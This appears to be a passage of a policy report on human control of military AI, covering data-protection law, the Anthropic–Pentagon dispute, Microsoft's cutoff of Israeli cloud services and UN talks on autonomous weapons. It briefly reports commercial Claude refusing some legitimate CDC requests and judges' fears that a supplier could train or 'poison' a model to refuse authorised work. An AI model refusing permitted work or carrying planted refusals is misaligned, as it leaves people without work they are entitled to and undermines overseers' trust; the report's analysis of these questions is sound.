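Human rights law comes closer to data protection. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Any state interference with it must have a clear and accessible legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security, and be necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights has drawn more specific duties from Article 8. In *Khelili v. Switzerland*, it ruled against the Geneva police for keeping a woman on file as a prostitute although she had always denied it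 and had never been convicted. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, it ruled against keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. An army bound by these rulings could not easily keep an old accusation in a checkpoint database for years after an acquittal.

The court has also applied Article 8 to face recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the authorities had used the technology to identify a man who protested alone in the Moscow metro, and then to find and arrest him. The court found a violation, partly because his offence was minor. But neither the judgment nor Article 8 establishes a general right to have a human check a match. Human review is one of several safeguards against arbitrary treatment, and a state could argue that it had chosen others.

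### Whether these rights survive abroad and in battle

The International Court of Justice held in 2004 that human rights treaties continue to apply in armed conflict and can bind a state in territory it occupies. Israel had argued otherwise. The United States has long maintained that its main treaty obligation on privacy, in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not apply outside its territory.

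How far these rights apply during active fighting is even more contentious. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia did not have jurisdiction, in the Convention's sense, over people caught up in the five days of fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia, because neither side controlled the area amid the chaos. But in July 2025 the court held that people affected by Russia's attacks in its invasion of Ukraine were within Russia's jurisdiction. How far these rights apply in battle may therefore depend on the kind of fighting, and perhaps on how future judges rule. A state can also formally suspend part of the right to private life in wartime, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

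Some states go further and hold that the law of war displaces these rights under the principle of *lex specialis*, by which a specific rule takes priority over a general one. The Open Legal Blog Archive post predicts that such states will argue that more lenient rules must replace peacetime duties because occupation creates special dangers. It adds that courts would struggle to test this argument because the information they need is often secret.

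The argument for displacement is strongest where the law of war has a rule on the same question. It regulates whom soldiers may attack and when they may intern a civilian, so a judge can apply those rules in place of the general law. It has no such rule on how long an army may keep a civilian's facial data. Supporters of displacement can reply that the law of war permits whatever it does not forbid, but this treats its drafters as having decided to allow face recognition when they had not imagined it.

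Other lawyers see little conflict between data protection, human rights law and the law of war, and think they reinforce one another. They argue that under all three, an army may use personal data only for the purpose for which it was collected, and must act to prevent foreseeable harm. They also argue that in wars against armed groups, civilians lose their protection from attack through what they do, so a program that labels someone a member of a group from his data is not enough to make him a lawful target.

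That conclusion is controversial, because many states think fighters in an organised armed group can be attacked as members, whatever they are doing at the time. The claim about purposes also goes further than the practice of most states, whose laws often let security agencies reuse data collected for something else. But a lawyer who rejects both points can still accept the duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and once an army has measured an error rate of 10%, the harm from those errors is foreseeable.

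### The same face match in three settings

Suppose a camera photographs the driver, and the software wrongly matches him with a wanted man, with a score just above the threshold. The camera's operators work for an EU member state, which is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and they want to hold him.

| | Police in a town | Army on exercise at home | Army in occupied territory |
|---|---|---|---|
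| EU law on automated decisions | Applies | Doubtful; depends on the activity | Does not apply to the operation |
| AI Act's two-person check | From December 2027, unless waived | Excluded if the use is exclusively military | Excluded |
| Human rights law | Applies | Applies | Applies, though some states dispute this |
| Law of occupation | No | No | Applies |

The police have the clearest duties. They may not arrest him on the match alone unless a law authorises this and lets him obtain human intervention. If the camera was scanning a public street live, the AI Act already forbids them to rely on the match alone. An officer who compares the photographs and asks the man for his identity card will probably satisfy both rules, and may notice the mistake. From December 2027, a second officer must separately confirm the match unless the state has waived that requirement.

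On exercise, soldiers use the same camera to guard a training area. The AI Act no longer applies if they use the camera exclusively for military purposes. It is uncertain whether the GDPR applies, because guarding an exercise could count as national security, and it may also depend on whether national law extends similar rules to the armed forces. In many countries the soldiers would have to hand the driver to the police, whose duties would then begin. The police should make their own comparison, because otherwise they would be basing an arrest on a match that no law required anyone to check.

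In occupied territory, no data protection rule obliges soldiers to review an AI system's match before they stop a man. The occupied country's data protection law does not bind them either, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive post. If they intern him, the Geneva Conventions entitle him to an appeal, and if they plan to attack him, they must take the precautions required for any attack. But if they turn his van back every morning or add him to a watchlist, he is protected only by the general rules on civil life and humane treatment and by a right to privacy whose application is open to dispute. The soldiers could therefore act on the same false match for months without breaking any rule that specifically requires a human to check it.

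If British soldiers were operating the camera, by contrast, the British GDPR would apply in all three settings, and a decision based solely on the driver's face would normally need a legal basis and safeguards. The army could claim the defence exemption, which would be difficult to justify for a routine exercise but easier in an occupation. The separate police rules would apply to a British police force.

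### The case for applying these rights to armies

Data protection law makes someone responsible for correcting inaccurate records. Nobody had that responsibility when American forces in Afghanistan lost track of which biometrics belonged to whom, or when a checkpoint tablet in East Jerusalem still showed a man's arrest after the courts had cleared him. A duty to keep data accurate would apply before any soldier saw a match, so it could prevent mistakes that a hurried reviewer would miss.

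It would also restrict the reuse of civilian data. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, argues that military processing takes place in a "regulatory vacuum", and that data people produced for ordinary purposes can be used to train a weapon without their knowledge. The group disputes the idea that more data makes such systems more accurate, because large collections also contain more noise, bias and errors of context. A defence exemption can also affect people who live far from any war because, the group adds, military technology tends to move into domestic use, as drones did when police forces and border guards adopted them.

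The argument about noise has limits, because more records can also clear someone, as the driver's delivery schedule might. An army's duty to verify its targets may require it to collect personal data, and Leah West's chapter in the NATO centre's volume is titled "Face Value: Precaution versus Privacy in Armed Conflict". Väljataga accepts in her foreword that privacy rules could create short-term obstacles for operations, but she asks armies to reassess how much data an activity needs, where the data come from, and whether they bring any military advantage. An army could drop useless data without harming its operations, and would then have fewer innocent people to investigate.

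The remaining argument is about redress. Ahmad Zaidan lost his case in an American court because he could not plausibly show that he was on a list of people to kill. A right of access, or an independent body that could check the list on his behalf, would have made it possible to find out whether he was.

### The case for exemption

Armies argue that telling people what data an army holds on them would help the enemy. If 50 members of an armed group each asked an army whether it had a file on them, truthful replies would reveal which of them it had identified. Refusing to answer only those with files would reveal the same thing, so the army would have to refuse everyone. Explaining why a program flagged someone could also expose an informer or teach others to avoid the behaviour that led to the flag.

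The usual procedures are also too slow for many military decisions. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request, while a commander under fire may have only a few minutes to decide. Nor can an attacker ask for a person's views before a lawful surprise attack on them. The Open Legal Blog Archive post adds the practical objection that soldiers learn some humanitarian law but may find data protection law unfamiliar.

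These are good reasons not to apply Article 22 unchanged to an army, but they don't justify exempting the army from human review. The civilian right combines human involvement in a decision with the person's right to know about it and contest it. Secrecy is a reason not to tell the driver and, for now, not to let him reply, but it is no reason to stop a second officer from reading his file. The British police rule already allows the police not to tell the person while requiring a human to reconsider the decision.

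When an army has to act quickly, urgency is a reason against a second review, but a watchlist entry may stand for years. The Americans who built a watchlist for Afghanistan had time to review the grounds for each name before any soldier reached a checkpoint. An army could review its database as often as it reviews a long detention, or more often, without delaying patrols. Campaigners want new international rules on such data, but a state could now require its own forces to carry out these reviews.

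Reviewing a file in secret protects a person less than hearing from them does. The reviewer works for the same army and sees the same records, so they may never hear the driver's explanation about the bread. The independent supervision that Convention 108+ requires would help, because a supervisor with security clearance can look for evidence elsewhere without revealing whose file it is. Mosab Abu Toha's file held no specific evidence, so such a supervisor could have told the army to take him off its list without disclosing who had named him.

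## Who may switch a system off: the Pentagon, Anthropic and Microsoft

Clearing one person's file does not stop a faulty program, so someone must also have the power to shut it off. In the US military, that power formally belongs to officers and officials, but disputes in 2025 and 2026 were over how much of it suppliers also hold.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main American rules on stopping a weapon. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though the directive does not specify the level. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack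 or get further input from the operator before continuing. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The armed forces must also test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and watch for changes in the software or surroundings that require new tests. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials, including the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

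The directive explicitly excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software built into a weapon to point out targets can count as part of the weapon, but a separate program that scores people on a headquarters computer generally doesn't. This follows from the directive's purpose, which is to prevent failures that lead to "unintended engagements". If a program wrongly nominates the delivery driver and an officer approves him as a target, the missile hits the man the officer intended. The weapon has worked as designed, and the error lies in software the directive does not cover.

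CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The duties to test it and provide a way to switch it off would then apply. But if an officer still approved each target, the software would probably count as semi-autonomous under the present categories, so it would avoid the senior review unless the Pentagon also changed the categories.

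### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The fullest account of what went wrong is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

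In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove the objection about weapons but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

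The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did not dispute that the law limits what it may do. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its position was that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

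Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

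Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase Claude out. The war with Iran began on 28 February, with Claude reportedly still in use.

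### Whether the company had a switch

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He alleged that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and that it might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

He later said that the first allegation referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company had never sought a role in approving operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes wording the company had offered, which disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The two accounts are compatible, because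 being able to call for an exception gives the Pentagon more freedom than an absolute ban, but an officer waiting for the company to answer could reasonably call that a veto.

The evidence went against the other allegation, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only offer a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. Michael warned the court on 17 March that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that it could not trust Anthropic not to "poison" a future model.

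The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic partly because one of the company's executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. If suppliers learn to avoid such questions, they will also be slower to discover that their products are failing.

### Two courts, two laws

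The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she held that it is aimed at covert acts, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also thought the stated fear of sabotage was a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

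The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case was pending. It was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent.

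Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges in the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train a model to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic being able to switch Claude off. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions".

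This kind of refusal happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody had meant to obstruct the agency, but an analyst whose program declines to answer may not be able to tell whether the refusal reflects the supplier's policy or a fault. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". The government conceded in California that this is true of most large AI models, so it supports testing all of them more than it supports excluding one.

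For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The rest of the government may use it, and Judge Lin's order still blocks the wider measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in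 late November.

Both courts ruled on how the government may treat a company that objects to the military using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for those purposes.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, after the two designations but before the main rulings on them, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to AI throughout defence and intelligence, so it covers the decision support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

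Agencies must ensure that their AI is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor how a system runs and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. Taken literally, this requires an agency to find out how many of the people its software flagged were innocent. The Pentagon in effect admitted that it could not monitor results this way when it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in certain strikes in Iraq. But the definition does not specify who does the monitoring or how quickly they must act, and the memorandum gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

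The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The rule on modifications makes sense for safety, because officers who know a program's error rate from last month's tests need to know that the program has not changed since. The ban on disabling a system has a drawback, however. If a supplier discovers that its face recognition software has begun to confuse brothers, it is not allowed to keep a means of switching the software off, and the memorandum does not require it to report the fault.

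In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to set those limits. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of some of the experiments on automation bias, approves of making commanders accountable for AI. He adds that this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people will trust this White House to do so. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC considers the memorandum's passages on civil liberties lip service.

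Those passages promise to protect the privacy of American citizens. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also applied to Americans. The two sides fought for months over personal data, but neither side's position would have helped a delivery driver in a foreign town. A program that scored Pakistani phone users would not obviously have breached Anthropic's policy.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should contain. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April.

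### Microsoft and the stored phone calls

Microsoft was able to switch a system off, and did so. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank.

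In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it brought in outside lawyers for a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records without listening to any calls. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Such records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not whether an analyst has misidentified someone.

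The decision ended particular subscriptions but left in place Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. It did not destroy the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the military's operations would not suffer. The unit therefore remained free to continue the surveillance without Microsoft.

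Microsoft could act because the services ran on its own computers. Memorandum 11 is meant to prevent any supplier from having that power over American forces. Microsoft acted because insiders had talked to journalists; its own monitoring had not found the problem.

### Who should hold the power to halt

The operator and the commander have to hold the power to stop a single strike or arrest, because nobody else can act in time. They are less suited to judging a whole program, because they see only their own part of its output and are under pressure to deliver results with it. The Israeli commanders who stopped mass-producing junior targets did so for reasons unrelated to Lavender's errors.

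A defence ministry can compare results across many units and order all of them to stop using a program. But the ministry may also depend on the program. Even after calling Claude an unacceptable threat, the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove it. Some delay was reasonable, since staff needed a replacement. But the same need means that a ministry that finds a dangerous fault in widely used software may be unable to stop using it quickly, whatever its legal powers. Having several competing suppliers, as the memorandum demands, would help.

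Parliaments are too slow to deal with a faulty program, but they are well placed to decide publicly and in advance which uses to forbid. But they rely on what ministers tell them. The law required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered against Anthropic, and Judge Lin found that his six identical letters contained no such explanation.

Courts can act quickly. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it and could afford to fight in court. Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom SKYNET had flagged, did not have that knowledge, and his case failed.

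The democratic objection to a supplier's veto is that voters cannot remove a company's directors as they can a government. A firm that blocks surveillance this year might next year block the defence of an ally, perhaps to protect its sales in another country. The operational objection is about reliability. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains of the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. If the software warns aircrews of missiles, an interruption could kill them. Switching a program off may also fail to protect civilians, because an army that loses its tool for estimating how many people are in a building may bomb the building anyway.

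Suppliers also know too little to judge particular cases. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, and Microsoft did not open the recordings. To judge a case, their employees would have to read intelligence files on the people concerned, which would intrude further into those people's lives.

The democratic objection is weaker when the people under surveillance have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote out the Israeli government, nor can Pakistani phone users vote out the American one. If the data are secret, they can't go to court either, and there may be no regulator with the right to inspect the data. In the case of the stored phone calls, the only outside checks that had any effect were a leak, the press and Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft was a poor substitute for an independent supervisor, but none had stepped in.

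This supports a supplier's right to refuse a use in advance, or to withdraw with notice when a customer breaks the terms. It gives much less support to disabling software during an operation. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A refusal on those terms is hardly a veto, since the Pentagon had other suppliers and Unit 8200 could take its recordings elsewhere. Still, it takes the customer time and money to replace the supplier, and a public refusal can alert a parliament to a practice it didn't know about. Companies will rarely refuse, though, if they can expect to lose their other government work as well.

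## The proposed international rules on human control

Rules for every army would need an agreement between states, because a supplier's terms bind only its customers and an American directive binds only American forces. Governments have discussed such an agreement for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 but could not agree on landmines, which frustrated governments then banned through a separate treaty.

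At the convention's review conference in 2021, the parties agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, a mandate that Human Rights Watch called vague. Two years later they asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", which could lead to a treaty, a code of conduct or no instrument at all. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

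### Control, limits and deactivation

The experts worked through a series of drafts. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. It lists measures by which states should ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
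- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself;
- a bar on the system significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

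The words "context-appropriate" let the amount and timing of human involvement vary, much as "appropriate levels" does in American policy. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in den Bosch asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. "Context-appropriate" allows either answer, so a government that wants an officer to confirm every target could accept it, as could one that thinks programming the weapon an hour earlier is enough.

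The limits on time, area and engagements are more concrete, and they would restrict how often a weapon could repeat a mistake. A weapon that picks the wrong target one time in ten would make an average of 0.5 mistakes if it could attack five times before someone checked the results, and 50 if it could attack 500 times. But the draft contains no figures, so a state could claim to have a limit even if it allowed 500 attacks.

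The "and/or" in the measure on deactivation is a serious weakness. A drone that circles a town for two hours and then destroys itself would meet the requirement even if nobody could recall it. If an analyst discovered after ten minutes that the target was a civilian bread van, the commander would have no way to fulfill the duty to cancel the attack.

The draft tells states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible", but doesn't name any. Other paragraphs call for understandable displays and for training in what the weapon can and cannot do. These may help, but a state could provide both without testing how many of the weapon's errors its operators catch.

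### What the final negotiations removed

According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the American delegation objected to the words "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations said was too weak to protect civilians. By the last day, delegates were using the phrase "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked them to put "human" before both nouns in its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Read literally, the later wording could let software exercise some of the control, although Human Rights Watch takes the adopted text to require human control.

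The July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the experts to restore it, but only for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank is unlikely to change its use, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The July draft had no such ban, and the ICRC was still calling for one after the November conference.

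Another change concerned how well people must understand a weapon. In den Bosch said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood" (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A state could meet the new wording by providing an accurate manual, even if no operator has read it.

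Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further cuts, which it attributes to pressure from states including Russia and the United States. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Investigators need traceability to find out which personal data led a weapon to a person. Human Rights Watch adds that the text now refers only to humanitarian law, whereas In den Bosch's summary has "international law applicable in armed conflict", which might leave some room for human rights law.

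RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a human to check targets set by AI before a strike. The December draft contained no requirement as explicit as this. Its nearest equivalent was the human assessment of legal obligations, which a commander could arguably make before launch.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations. It still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

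### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled at once. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that this effort failed and that early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

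According to Anews, the expert group will continue its work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty will still be able to block one in 2028.

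The number of supporters depends on how one measures support. In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty at the conference. The Assembly includes countries outside the convention, and voting for a resolution commits a government to less than negotiating a treaty does.

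Accounts of some countries' positions conflict. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 states demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, summarising The Guardian, reports that both preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. China abstained in October, but the same summary lists it among states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

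Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. On the other side, Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and the International Committee of the Red Cross stressed that the weapons' effects can be unpredictable.

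A voluntary instrument would leave every existing duty in force, so an army that attacked civilians would still break the law. But a government could ignore the more specific measures, such as limits on the number of engagements, without breaking any new obligation. United Nations transcripts show that some governments think they have accepted little so far. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

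### Why most decisions about people fall outside the text

The December draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". In September, In den Bosch recorded that coverage depends on a system's capability, whatever its main purpose. A missile battery with an automatic mode therefore seems to be covered even if its crew usually fires it manually.

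The text would not cover SKYNET, Lavender, the watchlists in Afghanistan or Maven unless an army built one of them into a weapon that attacks without further approval. The first three could not fire anything, and Maven's users order the strikes themselves. The ICRC's proposed ban has the same limit. It would prohibit a drone that hunts for the driver's face, but not software that matches his face and gives his name to an officer.

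The boundary also gives armies an incentive to add token human involvement, because the draft does not define how much an operator must do for it to count as "intervention". An army could build a weapon that waits for a keystroke before each attack, employ someone to press the key every few seconds, and argue that the rules don't apply. Strict rules for autonomous weapons might then lead to more operators approving attacks without assessing them. The experts could prevent this by defining intervention as an informed decision, and the December draft allows for later changes to its description of these weapons.

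Lists of people are also hard to classify. In den Bosch distinguished a category, within which the weapon chooses its own targets, from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular military formation. A drone looking for any man with a rifle is plainly choosing targets within a category. If officers give a drone photographs of 12 named men, they may say they have chosen a specific group, even if a scoring program proposed all 12 and nobody read the files. Lawyers could dispute whether a list of individuals qualifies, because his example was a formation.

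### The June exchanges and the proposals on data

Governments discussed decision support separately, at informal exchanges on military AI that the United Nations held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had rules to ensure, among other things, that these systems do not use data gathered in violation of human rights and that users can mentally cope with their speed and scale.

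The condition on speed and scale resembles the limit on a weapon's engagements. If an officer who now reviews 600 nominations in a ten-hour shift were limited to 20, they would have half an hour for each. This cap is easier to check than the quality of the officer's thinking, though a commander could evade it by counting a whole list as one nomination.

In March, Guyot and Moyes (2026) had made a similar proposal in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36. They want states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets, and later rules to prevent it from being the "primary basis" of life-and-death decisions. They reject the argument that such software could protect civilians. In their view, it has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, and imagined benefits should not outweigh harm people have already suffered.

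The point about who should have to produce evidence is fair, but a moratorium would also need a workable definition of "basis". A program that decides which 50 of 10,000 intercepted calls an analyst hears may largely determine who becomes a target, even though the analyst writes the nomination. A ban that covered such programs would cover much of modern intelligence work, but exempting them would leave most of the software's influence on targeting in place. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance, since the Pentagon has said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in some of its own strikes. The transparency that both groups also demand would have to come first.

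Guyot and Moyes also propose that people should have a right to reject the use of their personal data in these systems. Data protection law offers civilians comparable rights but largely exempts armies. The driver would find such a right difficult to use, because he would have to identify himself to an army that may suspect him. Real fighters would also have good reason to object, so the army might treat an objection as a sign of guilt. He might also withdraw the delivery records that could clear him.

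The proposal works better against the companies that hold the data. Guyot and Moyes want private firms to have a duty to protect people's right to refuse, so the driver could tell his phone company or a social network that he refuses, without contacting the army. The duty would not stop an army from intercepting his calls, and it would protect only people who had heard of the right, unless refusal were the default.

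Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), published for the June exchanges, says companies should set out which categories of personal data anyone may process for military purposes, on what legal basis, and with what safeguards and oversight. It also says states should stop using "defence" or "national security" as a blanket justification, and should suspend the use of AI for the use of force, including in decision support, until there are effective rules.

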